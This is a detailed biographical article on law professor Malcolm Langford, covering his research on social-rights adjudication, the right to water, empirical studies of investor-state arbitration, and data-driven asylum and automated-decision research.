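# Malcolm Langford: human-rights lawyer and University of Oslo law professor

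## Education, posts and research centres

Malcolm Langford is a professor of public law at the University of Oslo. Langford first worked on economic and social rights, such as the rights to water, housing, health care and social security, and later turned to data-based research on international arbitration. Since about 2020, Langford has also written on how governments use software to make decisions about people. Singapore Management University describes Langford as a "lawyer and social scientist" in its profile *Malcolm Langford*, which lists both the Oslo professorship and a post as co-director of TRUST, the Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI.

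Langford's AI post follows from his earlier work in both subject and method. People with a right to social security have an interest in how a welfare agency's software decides who gets paid. For most of his career, which began in economics in Australia, Langford has combined legal analysis with social science, and later with code.

### Economics and human rights in Australia

Langford's publication list, the University of Oslo's *Books*, begins in 1994 with a research report on the world market for desiccated coconut, from a Philippine perspective, for the Centre for Applied Economic Research at the University of New South Wales. An article on the gender wage gap of the 1990s followed in 1995 in *Australian Economic Papers*.

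Langford started writing about law at almost the same time, publishing two pieces on East Timor and the International Court of Justice in 1995 and 1996, the longer one with J. Delaney. Langford's publication list also includes *Indigenous Deaths in Custody 1989–1996*, an institutional report prepared by the Office of the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Social Justice Commissioner and published by Australia's Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission in 1996. Langford also wrote a short article on deaths in custody for the commission's news publication that year.

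By March 1996, Langford had combined economics and human rights in a note on a workshop about the economic dimensions of human rights. An article on the right to food in Australia followed in 1999, and a working paper on disability employment policy in 2000. These titles are weak evidence about formal training, but they show that Langford published in an economics journal before most of the human-rights work, so the use of statistics in Langford's later research did not come from a newly acquired interest.

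### From housing rights to the Norwegian Centre for Human Rights

In 2002 Langford became the founding director of the Right to Water Programme at the Centre on Housing Rights and Evictions (COHRE), a non-governmental organisation in Geneva. He held the post until 2006, according to the contributor note in The Portobello Bookshop's *The Human Right to Water*.

Beyond water, Langford's work for COHRE included a 166-page report on housing rights in Nairobi and two long guides for lawyers who take social-rights cases to court, the second with Aoife Nolan. In 2005 Langford, Virginia Roaf and Ashfaq Khalfan also wrote a concept paper on indicators for the right to water, which would measure how far people enjoy the right. Such indicators are needed to tell whether a country is getting closer to what a treaty requires. Langford returned to the problem in 2012, when he and Sakiko Fukuda-Parr co-edited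 a journal issue on quantifying human rights.

Langford moved to Norway soon after his time at COHRE. Between October 2007 and December 2009 he produced five reports on South Africa for the Norwegian Centre for Human Rights, part of the University of Oslo. The bookseller Schweitzer's author note for his 2008 collection *Social Rights Jurisprudence* lists him as a research fellow at the centre and director of its Human Rights and Development Research Group. LawTransform's *People*, a set of biographies from about 2017, adds a third title there, director of the Socio-Economic Rights Programme.

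Langford was still a research fellow at the centre in June 2011. That month, in *Reasonable or Risky* (Langford 2011), he considered whether Norway should ratify a new complaints procedure for economic, social and cultural rights. Norway's National Institution of Human Rights had commissioned the paper.

### The doctorate

By then Langford was also working on a PhD in law at Oslo, funded by a Faculty of Law fellowship. The University of Oslo's *About the Project* gives the project period as 2010–2013. His research and doctoral posts were probably the same job from 2010, since "research fellow" is a common English translation of the Norwegian *stipendiat*, a salaried doctoral fellow. The Ford Foundation and the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave money for two related books, one on whether governments comply with social-rights judgments and one on South Africa.

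The thesis, which appears in the University of Oslo's *Disputations* as *Social Rights Adjudication: An Interdisciplinary Perspective*, is about whether judges should decide cases on social rights. An older debate was about justiciability, or whether a court can decide claims about a right and order a remedy. In his project description, Langford called this question "somewhat antediluvian", since courts in every region of the world had begun, to varying degrees, to decide such cases. He took other objections more seriously. A court that orders a government to build houses or supply a medicine is in effect directing public money, which voters elected other people to spend, and its judges may know little about housing budgets or drug prices.

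Langford began by asking what normative and legal basis this kind of judging has, when it works better than other ways of interpreting and enforcing rights, and how likely acceptable forms of it are to emerge in practice. In an abstract that the University of Oslo published with the programme for his midway evaluation on 30 May 2012, he argued for a "responsive" model of adjudication. Judges who follow this model are legal positivists, who take their authority from the law as it stands and not from their own moral views, but they stay open to the particular claims of victims and lawmakers.

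Langford proposed to try the model out on five disputes:

- whether social rights are human rights at all;
- whether judges are competent to interpret them and to handle the institutional task;
- whether judicial review of them is democratically legitimate;
- whether the resulting judgments protect people;
- whether litigation changes society.

Langford brought in qualitative and quantitative methods from political science and economics because philosophy and legal doctrine, though very useful in arguments about democratic legitimacy, cannot show whether families who won an eviction case kept their homes.

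The finished thesis draws on case law from more than 30 countries and makes what the University of Oslo's *Trial lecture* calls "a conditional case" for social rights adjudication. Langford concluded that judges can rule on many aspects of these rights. When a case seriously strains their expertise or democratic standing, he argued, they should use "differentiated and reflexive techniques", which roughly means adjusting how they review a policy to suit the case. He also found that courts had helped to reduce poverty and inequality, though how much depended on the design of the adjudicating institution and on outside factors. The finding about poverty is the hardest to establish, because a government that loses in court might have changed its policy anyway.

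The defence came later than the project period suggests. In the University of Oslo's *Dekanvedtak* (2014), dated 14 February, the dean, Hans Petter Graver, still called Langford a *stipendiat* while appointing Langford acting leader of the Human Rights and Development group for half a year. Langford's summary for the defence also mentions the Norwegian parliament's partial acceptance of social rights in the constitution, so the defence took place after parliament voted on that in May 2014. Mads Andenæs of Oslo chaired the committee. Philip Alston of New York University was first opponent, the examiner who opens the public questioning, and Eva Brems of Ghent University was the third member.

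### LawTransform, PluriCourts and the Oslo chair

Langford's next posts were in Bergen and Oslo. In Bergen, he was a senior researcher at the Chr. Michelsen Institute (CMI), an independent, non-profit development research institution. According to CMI's *Who we are*, most of its income comes from research grants and commissioned studies, with the Research Council of Norway and aid agencies among the main sources.

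In 2014 CMI and the University of Bergen founded the Centre on Law and Social Transformation (LawTransform). CMI owns it together with the university's faculties of law and social sciences, according to the University of Bergen's *Centre on Law & Social Transformation (LawTransform)*. Its researchers study what happens when people use law and courts as a political strategy, including long legal battles over abortion or climate policy in which every side goes to court. Langford was its co-director, with the political scientist Siri Gloppen as director. Gloppen and Liv Tønnessen are now its co-directors.

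Langford held the Bergen posts alongside one at Oslo. A second 2017 contributor note, in The Portobello Bookshop's *Social Rights Judgments and the Politics of Compliance*, lists Langford as an associate professor at Oslo's Faculty of Law. By September 2019 the student newspaper *Universitas* was using *jusprofessor* ("law professor") in a headline about Langford's teaching, so Langford was probably promoted to full professor between 2017 and 2019.

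Oslo also had PluriCourts, a centre of excellence that studied whether international courts and tribunals have a right to the authority they exercise. Andreas Føllesdal and Geir Ulfstein, who had supervised Langford's thesis, founded and led it, and the Research Council of Norway funded it from 2013 to 2023, according to the University of Oslo's *PluriCourts*. Its lawyers, political scientists and philosophers studied courts for human rights, trade, criminal law and the law of the sea, among others.

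At PluriCourts, Langford worked on investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor sues a state before appointed arbitrators, usually under a treaty. Singapore Management University lists Langford as a former visiting fellow of PluriCourts. Langford and the researcher Taylor St John led a project hosted by the centre, Compliance Politics and International Investment Disputes (COPIID). The project was still running when PluriCourts closed in 2023, and Oslo's Department of Public and International Law took it over, according to the University of Oslo's *Looking in the rearview mirror*.

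Getting states to comply with rulings is a problem for both investors with treaty claims and the slum residents in the COHRE reports, though the two groups otherwise have little in common. A tribunal can order a state to pay an investor, and a constitutional court can order it to provide water, but neither has much power to make the state obey. Langford co-edited the book on compliance with constitutional court rulings, which had Ford Foundation funding, before COPIID took up compliance in investment cases.

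### Software and the state

Several of Langford's other posts already involved technology or institutional reform. Langford directed the Centre of Experiential Legal Learning, a teaching centre at Oslo, and the ISDS Academic Forum, a group of scholars attached to the United Nations talks on reforming investment arbitration. According to Singapore Management University, Langford has led or co-led more than 13 externally funded projects, including Digital Lawyer and NORDASIL, which applies data science to migration law. In April 2020 Langford and five co-authors completed a report on electronic justice in Croatia for the Norwegian Court Administration.

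In the same year Langford published "Taming the Digital Leviathan", a six-page essay on automated decision-making and international human rights. Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or largely determine, decisions about people. The software can be rule-based or use machine learning. A rule-based system applies rules written by people, step by step, an approach Langford calls "expert design". For example, a benefits program might check an applicant's age, income and residence against the statute and grant or refuse the claim. A machine-learning system learns from past examples how to classify or predict. An agency might train such a system on old files in which caseworkers had found overpayments, then use it to pick out new claims for inspection.

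The difference matters to a lawyer because when a rule-based system refuses a claim, someone can in principle trace the refusal to a particular rule and compare that rule with the law. A pattern that software has drawn from thousands of old files may not match any written rule. Langford calls the larger object of study a technological system, meaning the tools together with the people, rules and institutions that use them. That definition includes the caseworker who accepts the software's answer and the court that hears the appeal.

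A year after the essay, Langford contributed a chapter called "Alston and Artificial Intelligence" to an Oxford volume in honour of Philip Alston, who had been the first opponent at Langford's doctoral defence. Langford also began working with computer scientists and statisticians, and is an associate fellow of Integreat, a Norwegian centre of excellence for machine learning that uses existing knowledge as well as data.

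In 2025, the Research Council of Norway chose TRUST as one of the country's new national AI centres. Sources differ slightly on Langford's role there. Singapore Management University calls him co-director, while *Tillit til KI* ("Trust in AI"), his slides for a November 2025 seminar, uses the Norwegian title *nestleder*, or deputy leader. *We're happy to be one of the research partners* (2025), a notice from NGI, one of the centre's partners, names Arnoldo Frigessi as centre director. "Deputy leader" is the safer description because Langford uses it himself and it fits with Frigessi's position.

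## Enforcing rights to water, housing and social security in court

Before Langford turned to software, he mainly studied whether people should be able to sue, as well as vote or protest, when a government fails to provide the water, housing or benefits that a constitution or treaty promises them. Many lawyers and politicians resisted the idea, arguing that economic and social rights are not something courts can properly decide.

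### The objection and Langford's answer

The objection rests on the same doubts about judges' mandate and expertise that Langford took up in his thesis. On expertise, the American legal theorist Lon Fuller warned about "polycentric" disputes, in which a ruling on one point affects many others. If a court orders free water for one township, the city may have to take the money from clinics or from another township's pipes, and the people who lose out are not heard in court. Some liberals would therefore confine judges to negative rights, such as freedom from arbitrary detention, which a government can supposedly respect by leaving people alone.

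Courts are hearing a growing number of cases about rights to water, housing and social security, according to *Does it Matter* (Schiel, Langford and Wilson, 2020), which cites Langford's 2008 collection *Social Rights Jurisprudence*. This growth does not show that courts should hear such cases, but Langford gave his reasons for thinking they should in a 2015 article on judicial review, the power of judges to have the final word on questions of rights.

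He began with the reason philosophers usually give, that judges interpret rights better than politicians do. Judges see how a general law affects a particular person, they hear evidence at some distance from electoral pressure, and most must explain their decisions. Langford thought these features gave courts only a modest advantage. His main example was the case of Mrs Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist. South Carolina refused her unemployment benefits because she would not work on Saturdays, and in 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled in her favour by seven votes to two. In 1990 it voted five to four to loosen or abandon the strict test it had used in her case. Congress then passed a law to protect religious freedom, unanimously in the House and with three votes against in the Senate, and the court partly overturned it. It is hard to tell from this history which institution understands religious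 freedom better.

Langford therefore put more weight on what courts do for a political system. They can reassure groups that fear losing elections and structure public arguments about rights. They can also hold a government to its commitments, which matters most for social rights. Langford divided this accountability into answerability, where officials must explain and justify what they did, and enforceability, where they face a sanction if the explanation is poor. Judges can demand an explanation without knowing more about housing than the housing ministry does. In *Airey v Ireland*, the European Court of Human Rights held the state responsible for what its divorce law did to spouses who could not afford a lawyer, without telling Ireland to simplify that law. Ireland then created civil legal aid for family matters.

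In the article, Langford also defended the judges' mandate. Most rights cases in India and Colombia, he wrote, concern commitments already in legislation. A judge who orders an agency to pay a benefit that parliament enacted is hardly overruling the voters. Leaving social rights out is not neutral either. Jeremy Waldron, a leading critic of judicial review, had warned that judges who can enforce property rights but not welfare rights may strike down laws meant to help the poor. Langford used this point to argue that accountability should cover what governments fail to do as well as what they do.

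Waldron's main complaint is harder to answer. Reasonable people disagree about what rights require, and he saw no good reason for judges to settle the matter for everyone else. Langford's argument deals with this fairly well on answerability, since a minister who has to defend a policy in court can still choose it. It is weaker on enforceability, because once a court fixes the number of litres or houses, the judges have made the choice themselves, and it is fair to ask who authorised them. The flexible forms of review that Langford recommended in his thesis reduce the problem, but judges still decide when to hold back.

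Countries with good human-rights records can also question whether they need judges to enforce these rights at all. That question is relevant to the complaints procedure that Langford assessed for Norway in 2011. Under this procedure, which is part of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, people can take a complaint against their state to a UN committee. ESCR-Net, an international network of social-rights groups, lists Langford under its working groups on strategic litigation and on this procedure.

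In the 2015 article, Langford disputed the constitutional scholar Ran Hirschl's claim that Nordic parliaments protect rights well by checking laws before they pass them. He argued that the Nordic record includes serious violations against Roma, Sami, prisoners and children in institutions, and that safeguards can weaken. He added that ratification by Norway or Sweden puts pressure on other states to follow, though he admitted that a ratifying state takes on a definite burden for a diffuse benefit. The point about violations is stronger because it gives people inside the country a reason to want the procedure.

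### Tully and Langford on the right to water

Langford had earlier worked through many of these questions in relation to water, which the covenant does not mention. Article 11 recognises a right to an adequate standard of living, "including food, clothing and housing". In November 2002 the UN committee that monitors the covenant issued General Comment No. 15, an authoritative but non-binding interpretation. The committee reasoned that the word "including" left the list open and that water belonged on it, as one of the most fundamental conditions for survival. It also derived a right to water from the covenant's right to health.

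Stephen Tully attacked this reasoning in the *Netherlands Quarterly of Human Rights* in 2005, and Langford replied in the same journal the next year. Langford revisited the exchange in *Tragedy or triumph of the Commons?*, a paper from late 2006. Tully argued that if the committee could add a right to water, it could add almost anything, so states would have to amend the covenant first. Langford answered that the committee admits only rights as basic as food, clothing and housing, and that an interpretation with a sound legal basis needs no amendment.

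Tully also thought the committee should respect the drafters' decision to leave water out. Langford had found nothing in the drafting records to show that the drafters opposed adding it later. When Tully pointed out that no UN agency had sole responsibility for water, Langford called the argument "rather nonsensical", since clothing has no agency either.

Tully and Langford disagreed partly about whether a separate right to water would be useful. Tully would have left water under the rights to food, housing and health, and doubted that a separate right would help people without access or restrain multinational water companies. He also criticized the committee for placing no direct obligations on those companies, which Langford found paradoxical because Tully thought the committee had gone too far. Langford argued that the covenant binds states, which must regulate the companies, and that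 water had received little steady attention as part of other rights.

Their underlying disagreement was about how far a committee of experts may develop a treaty that governments signed. Langford was personally involved in the issue, having run COHRE's Right to Water Programme. Nina Reiners notes in *General Comment No. 15 on the Right to Water (2002)* that his defence drew on his own insights into how the committee reached its decision.

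Governments have since mostly accepted Langford's conclusion. The United States rejected the right in 2007, but in 2010 the UN General Assembly recognised a human right to water and sanitation with the support of 122 governments, and the Human Rights Council affirmed it by consensus in 2011. These decisions gave the right political backing that it did not clearly have in 2002. But Tully had a point about procedure. *States as bystanders of legal change* traces the general comment to a coalition of independent experts and advocates who took over after states withdrew. Reiners reports that in 2014 the General Assembly demanded that such committees consult states when drafting general comments.

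### The Mazibuko case

South Africa's constitution already guaranteed access to sufficient water, so the right there did not depend on the general comment, but the constitution did not say how much is sufficient. In July 2006 Lindiwe Mazibuko and four other residents of Phiri, a poor township in Soweto, went to court over this and over the prepaid meters that Johannesburg had installed there. The city gave every household 6,000 litres a month free, and people had to buy credit for anything more. The free water came to about 200 litres a day, which is 50 litres each in a household of four, 25 in a household of eight and under 17 in a household of twelve, so the policy was hardest on large households.

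On 30 April 2008 the High Court ruled for the residents. According to Down To Earth's *South Africa's water judgement* (2008), Judge M. P. Tsoka set aside the 25-litre limit, ordered 50 litres per person per day and held that the city could not impose the meters.

Langford commented in January 2009, before either of the higher courts had ruled. In Woodhouse and Langford (2009), *Crossfire*, the water consultant Melvin Woodhouse argued that the law can protect a right to water only if it sets one minimum for everyone, about 50 litres. He feared that if the amount were negotiable, the rich and powerful would use the right to claim more. Langford replied that the 50-litre figure assumes a largely rural setting without showers or flush toilets, that some experts recommend 100 litres, and that people living with HIV/AIDS need more than average. He added that a single number hides unequal shares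 and unaffordable prices. He wanted absolute minimums, perhaps 50 litres in many countries and 20 in some, but also wanted states to keep improving on them.

Langford disagreed with Woodhouse's view that the High Court was applying an international standard. As he understood the judgment, Tsoka accepted 25 litres as a reasonable national minimum but found that Johannesburg, given its resources, was unreasonable in refusing to provide 50. He wrote that this was South Africa's usual test of reasonableness with "some teeth".

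Two months later, in *The City of Johannesburg & Others v L Mazibuko & Others* (2009), the Supreme Court of Appeal lowered the amount of water the city had to provide to 42 litres a day for each Phiri resident who could not pay, as far as the city's resources reasonably allowed. The city had to give registered indigent households that amount while it rewrote its policy. The court also found the meters unlawful, but only because the by-laws did not authorise them, and gave the city two years to fix this.

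In October 2009 the residents lost their whole case in the Constitutional Court of South Africa, which held that the free water policy was reasonable and left the original allowance in place. The court also found the meters lawful and rejected the claims that they were discriminatory or a step backwards, according to ESCR-Net's *Lindiwe Mazibuko & Others v City of Johannesburg & Others*, which also reports that activists were dismayed. COHRE, Langford's former organisation, had taken part as a friend of the court.

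The outcome is awkward for Langford's position in his exchange with Woodhouse. Like Tsoka, the highest court asked whether the policy was reasonable, but it reached the opposite answer. When a test depends on context, claimants get as much protection as the judges hearing the case are willing to give, whereas a fixed minimum of 50 litres would have made it harder for the city to win. Langford's minimums would not have settled the matter, because 25 litres lies between them.

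### When governments comply

Winning in court achieves little if the government ignores the judgment. Langford treats compliance as a political problem, as the title of the 2017 book he co-edited, *Social Rights Judgments and the Politics of Compliance*, suggests. In the 2015 article he described two ways courts without "purse or sword" can get results. They can use their own authority by designing a suitable remedy, or others, such as a social movement or officials who already wanted the change, can use the judgment as leverage. Some critics expect the benefits to go to middle-class litigants, who can afford lawyers and long cases. Langford called the evidence on this mixed.

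His 2006 paper describes a case in which the authorities complied well with a court order. In Córdoba, Argentina, an overloaded sewage plant was polluting communal water sources, and an advocacy group sued. The court ordered the municipality to limit the damage and the province to supply the plaintiffs with 200 litres of safe water a day until they had a public connection. Langford reports that the municipality drew up a sewage plan budgeted at US$7.75 million and reserved its sewage taxes for the sewage system, while the province began laying pipes. The repairs helped many people besides the plaintiffs.

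He contrasted this with Ireland and Greece, which had well-funded programmes meant to help Travellers and Roma get water. Most of the projects failed because neighbours were hostile, local authorities lacked the will to act, and national governments would not hold them to account. Money was apparently not the main obstacle. These were spending programmes, not court orders, but a court judgment would have depended on the same local councils to carry it out.

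Governments may also comply before anyone sues. *Does it Matter* cites Langford's work on South African housing cases for the idea that states "constitution-proof" their policies to avoid losing in court. If so, counting obeyed judgments understates a right's effect. This effect is difficult to prove because no one can observe the policy a government would otherwise have adopted.

### Constitutional rights and access to water

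One way around this is to look at whether people have water rather than at judgments. In an early attempt, P. B. Anand compared six countries that had put the right to water in their constitutions with four that had not, and found no observable effect. Ten countries are too few to separate the effect of the right from everything else that affects water supply. Schiel, Langford and Wilson used data from 123 countries for 2000 to 2015.

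Their outcome was the share of the population with at least basic drinking water, meaning in essence an acceptable source within a 30-minute round trip, queueing included. They ran regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. The others here included income per head, population, urbanisation, land area, ethnic division and whether the country was a democracy. They measured constitutional rights in four ways:

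- the number of economic, social and cultural rights that courts can enforce;
- the number of all such rights, including merely aspirational ones;
- whether the constitution has a right to food and water;
- whether it has a right to health.

None of the four measures had a statistically significant association with access on its own. The authors then tested whether the association depends on what they call democratic governance. With stronger rule of law, the association between rights and access became more positive for all three measures they tested, which excluded the count of enforceable rights. With more civil-society participation, it became more positive only for the right to health. Independence of the highest court did not make the association more positive, and most estimates were in the opposite direction.

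The paper concludes that constitutional rights can improve access to water where governance is good, but its figures for the right to health are a reason for more caution. Estimated access rises from about 82% at the weakest rule of law to 86% at the strongest in countries with that right, and falls from about 94% to 84% in countries without it. Most of the change in the gap between the groups therefore comes from the fall in the second group, and it is hard to see why better rule of law would leave fewer people with water. Where the rule of law is strongest, the groups are only two points apart and their margins of error overlap.

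A regression like this cannot show that the rights caused the difference. An earlier study by Anderson and Langford found that government effectiveness was significantly related to water access, but the 2020 regressions do not control for it. Competent governments may be better at both upholding the law and supplying water. Langford's 2015 article suggests another explanation for the poor results at the weak end. Authoritarian states sometimes adopt bills of rights to distract from repression, and such a government might well neglect its water supply too.

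The result on court independence bears directly on justiciability, because if lawsuits were the main way constitutional rights bring people water, the rights should do most good where the top court is independent. The authors suggest that national institutions affect water less because it is a local service, and the three of them examined local institutions in a 2022 article with Christopher Faulkner. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. They also note that few court cases on water exist, so there may have been little litigation for the data to capture.

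Other research gives the general idea some support. *Does it Matter* cites a study of 157 countries by Matsuura, who found that infant and under-five mortality fell when countries added a right to health to their constitutions. The effect was large where democratic governance was strong.

In *The Human Right to Water in a Global Pandemic* (2020), Schiel, Wilson and Langford advised activists to focus more on democratic governance and not to rely on constitutional rights. This advice goes further than their data. Rule of law on its own was associated with better access, but in the right-to-health regression this was true only in countries that had that right, which is a reason for activists to want both the right and the rule of law.

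## Using data and code to study and teach law

By the time of the water regressions, Langford had spent some years counting the people who work in investor-state arbitration and the roles they hold. An investor-state tribunal usually has three members. The investor appoints one, the state appoints another, and the third presides. None of them is a permanent judge, so a lawyer can sit as arbitrator in one case while acting as counsel in another, which arbitration lawyers call double hatting. The arbitrator Philippe Sands described the danger of a lawyer spending the morning drafting an award on a contested legal point and the afternoon arguing the same point for a client.

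Ghana faced a similar situation when Telekom Malaysia, which was suing it, appointed Emmanuel Gaillard as arbitrator. Gaillard was also counsel for a consortium in annulment proceedings over a claim against Morocco, a case Ghana was relying on in its defence. The Hague District Court told Gaillard to choose between the two roles, and he gave up the counsel role.

### Counting double hats

Critics had complained about double hatting since at least 2003, but nobody had measured it until Langford, Behn and Lie (2017) did so in *The Revolving Door in International Investment Arbitration*. They used a PluriCourts database of 1,039 proceedings up to 1 January 2017: 831 arbitrations under treaties, 118 under contracts or national investment laws, and 90 attempts to annul an award. They identified 3,910 participants, including 629 arbitrators and 2,699 lawyers. The others were mostly expert witnesses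 and tribunal secretaries.

They then turned the list into a network in which each person is a node and a link joins two people who worked on the same case. They weighted the links by role, because some roles carry more power. A presiding arbitrator counts as 1, a party-appointed arbitrator as 0.75, counsel as 0.5, a secretary as 0.375 and a witness as 0.25. They also gave a lawyer's link to the arbitrator their own side appointed more weight (1.25) than the link to the other side's arbitrator (0.75). They ranked everyone with two algorithms, PageRank and HITS, which use all the paths through the network, so that a tie to a well-connected person counts for more than a tie to a newcomer.

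The weights, which the authors call "somewhat arbitrary", affect the order. Brigitte Stern had the most appointments as arbitrator, 88, but states had chosen her for 82 of them. Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, who presided in 38 of her 56 cases, ranked first. Stanimir Alexandrov ranked 23rd among arbitrators and sixth in the full network, which included his 31 cases as counsel. An unweighted count also shows concentration at the top, with the 25 busiest arbitrators, 4% of the total, holding 991 of the 2,676 appointments.

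The authors measured double hatting itself with a simpler index. A person gets two points for each calendar year in which they held at least two different roles in at least two cases. Gaillard ranked first with 40 points, for 20 such years. The index doesn't account for the number or length of overlaps within a year, so one brief overlap scores as much as ten long ones.

Some arbitration lawyers had said that double hatting was dying out. The 25 highest scorers earned a combined 35 to 50 points a year from 2005 on, out of a possible 50. The authors interpreted this as stability, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because people who reach the top of an all-time list must have double hatted for many years. Among everyone else, the practice rose until 2014 and then fell sharply.

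The best-known figure comes from a shorter companion paper, *The Ethics and Empirics of Double Hatting*, in which Langford, Behn and Lie used a slightly different count of 1,077 cases. They found that in 509 of them (47%), at least one arbitrator was acting as counsel in another case at the time. In 190 of those 509, a lawyer in the case was also sitting as arbitrator elsewhere. In another 118 cases, only the lawyers were double hatting.

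According to the companion paper, Sands and some other critics of double hatting are not among the top 100 on the index, but the annex to the longer article gives Sands 16 points, which puts him about 38th. The slip does not affect the 47% figure, but it weakens the authors' suggestion that the critics had chosen to abstain.

### What the figures can show about bias

Neither paper tests whether double hatters decide cases differently. A case counts towards the 47% if an arbitrator is counsel in any other investment case, even one that raises unrelated issues. A test for bias would have to compare how double hatters and other arbitrators vote on the same legal point. Even then, a difference in votes might arise because investors and states pick arbitrators whose views they expect to like.

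Many awards and lists of counsel are not public, and the database leaves out most confidential commercial arbitration. It would miss an arbitrator's work as counsel in such cases, so double hatting is probably more extensive than it appears.

Langford and his colleagues' objection to double hatting therefore rests on appearances. They thought the practice could give a reasonable outsider justifiable doubts about an arbitrator's impartiality, which is the test in the International Bar Association's guidelines. That is a fair reason for a rule, since courts apply a similar standard to judges, but it does not show that any particular award was wrong.

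Defenders of double hatting say that qualified arbitrators are scarce and that lawyers cannot give up their clients after a first appointment. Langford and his co-authors answered that more than 600 people had already served as arbitrators, and that only a minority of the top 25 double hatters seemed to be moving from one career to the other. The figure of 600 is weaker evidence than they suggest, because many of those people may have served only once, and a state with billions at stake may not want them.

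Anthea Roberts (2017) raised the more serious point about careers in *A Possible Approach to Transitional Double Hatting in Investor-State Arbitration*, warning that a strict rule against double hatting could harm "generational renewal and diversity". Only two of the 25 busiest arbitrators were women, and newcomers are the most likely to need income from both roles. Roberts suggested allowing double hatting for a limited number of years or cases, and noted that the Oslo team had the statistics to test where the limits should be.

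### The UN reform talks

By then, states were discussing the future of investor-state arbitration at the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), and arbitrators' independence was a main concern. As director of the ISDS Academic Forum, Langford could bring research into these talks. In October 2019 the forum issued a concept paper by Langford, Daniel Behn and Maria Chiara Malaguti on how to appoint adjudicators in a future system.

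The following year Langford co-edited a journal issue that matched states' concerns with possible reforms. His co-editors included Kaufmann-Kohler, who had come first in the 2017 ranking. For the issue, Langford, Behn and Laura Létourneau-Tremblay wrote a 63-page survey of the empirical research, subtitled "What Do We Know? Does It Matter?"

The options for a UN code of conduct included a full ban on double hatting, a qualified ban and a mere duty to disclose it, according to *Between Roles Reassessing the Regulation of Double Hatting in Investment Arbitration*. The 47% figure helps to show that the problem warrants a rule, but not which one. A qualified ban might apply only where two cases share a party or a legal issue, and the index does not record such overlaps. It is also unclear how much the figures influenced the delegates, since senior arbitrators had been making the ethical argument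 for years.

### Who wrote the award?

Langford also worked on the question of who writes arbitration awards, which lists of names can't answer. Three arbitrators sign an award, but someone else may have drafted parts of it. After Russia lost to the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, it argued that the tribunal's assistant had done too much of the work. According to Russia's figures, given in Wolters Kluwer's *The Challenge of the Yukos Award*, the assistant worked 3,006 hours on the case, 40% to 70% more than each arbitrator.

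*Computational stylometry* (Behn, Lie and Langford 2020) is about predicting who writes investment awards. Stylometry identifies an author by measurable habits of style. Locker (2019) explains in *Because the computer said so!* that the computational form relies on models that sort texts by author. A researcher first needs texts whose authors are known. The habits measured are often the frequencies of common words, which writers choose without much thought and which depend less on the topic than words like "expropriation" do. A classifier, the software that assigns texts to authors, learns each person's pattern. The researcher then measures its accuracy on other texts by known authors that were not used to train it.

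Here is an invented example with two candidates and three words, counted per 10,000 words of text:

| Word | Arbitrator A | Assistant B | Disputed chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| upon | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| whether | 30 | 22 | 24 |
| thus | 4 | 15 | 13 |

The simplest classifier adds up the differences. The chapter is 7 + 6 + 9 = 22 away from the arbitrator and 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 away from the assistant, so the classifier picks the assistant. A real study would use far more words and adjust for how much each one normally varies.

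Awards are hard to analyse with this method because several people may edit the same paragraph and long passages repeat what the parties argued. A classifier given only two candidates will also pick one of them even if a third person wrote the text. Researchers tried stylometry on the opinions of Frank Easterbrook, an American judge who lets each clerk draft one opinion, and identified the clerks' work better than chance but not with complete reliability.

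Even a perfect classifier would not settle the legal question. In the Yukos litigation, a Dutch court of appeal accepted that linguists can analyse who most likely wrote a text, but said they cannot determine whether that person wrote on his own authority or on the arbitrators' instructions. The court held that Russia had not shown that the assistant took part in the decision.

### Limits on treating law as data

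In 2024 Langford and Runar Lie published an article on the wider trend, "The Computational Turn in International Law". They had already called their own weights arbitrary in their 2017 article with Behn, and warned that a network is often a snapshot that deals poorly with change over time, so an arbitrator who retired years ago can still look powerful.

The same techniques work on judgments. *Towards a Computational Turn in European Migration Law* (2026) describes a network of migration cases at the European Court of Human Rights, linked by citations. A keyword search found 3,273 cases, of which 1,174 formed the main network, with 4,613 links. Such a network can reveal influential cases that lawyers overlook, but a citation count doesn't show whether the later court followed the earlier case or only mentioned it.

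The law can also obstruct this kind of research. In 2019 France made it a crime to reuse the names of judges in published decisions to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work. Langford attacked the ban that June on the legal site Verfassungsblog, under the headline "France Criminalises Research on Judges". He had an obvious interest in the matter, because the double-hatting index ranks named people by their professional conduct and the ban would seem to forbid a similar index of French judges. Judges can reasonably fear that litigants will use such profiles to seek out a friendly court. But a ban on all comparison also stops researchers from finding out whether the outcome of a case depends on who hears it.

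A second obstacle is privacy. In 2022 Langford, Emily Weitzenboeck, Pierre Lison and M. Cyndecka wrote an article on whether anyone can anonymise unstructured data, such as free text, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, but information counts as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person it concerns by means they are reasonably likely to use.

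An asylum interview is harder to anonymise than a spreadsheet, where a researcher can delete the column of names. The applicant's village, the date of an arrest and a brother's job may together identify one person, and deleting all of them may leave nothing worth studying. The agency usually keeps the original too, and anyone with access to it could match the edited copy to it. If that possibility alone makes the copy personal data, free text can hardly ever be anonymous. A reading of the law based on the actual risk of identification would allow more text to count as anonymous.

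*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) reports a test of whether large language models could identify people in Swiss court rulings. The risk of identification was low where the courts had anonymised the rulings well, though the researchers expected it might grow. Models have improved a great deal since the test, so the result may no longer hold.

### NORDASIL and the asylum files

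Langford's largest data project, NORDASIL, deals with this kind of text. It is a collaboration between the universities of Copenhagen, Oslo and Uppsala, and has about 15 million Norwegian kroner in funding from the Nordic research funder NordForsk. Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen of Copenhagen leads it, and Langford is one of several co-leaders, according to the Nordic Asylum Law & Data Lab's *Nordic Refugee Determination*.

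The researchers want to know what shapes asylum decisions and why similar applicants get different results in neighbouring countries. In one comparison by the Nordic Asylum Law & Data Lab, Denmark granted asylum to 99.5% of Eritreans, Norway to 89% and Sweden to 83%. Differences between the applicants could explain some of that gap, so the team needed the case files as well as the totals.

The team collected more than 850,000 case files from the three countries, some with interview transcripts and medical reports. The Norwegian part covers people who applied between January 2009 and September 2023. It contains personal data, so the project relies on the GDPR's provisions for research in the public interest. The University of Oslo limited access to three researchers, including Langford, and planned to delete the files after 31 December 2025.

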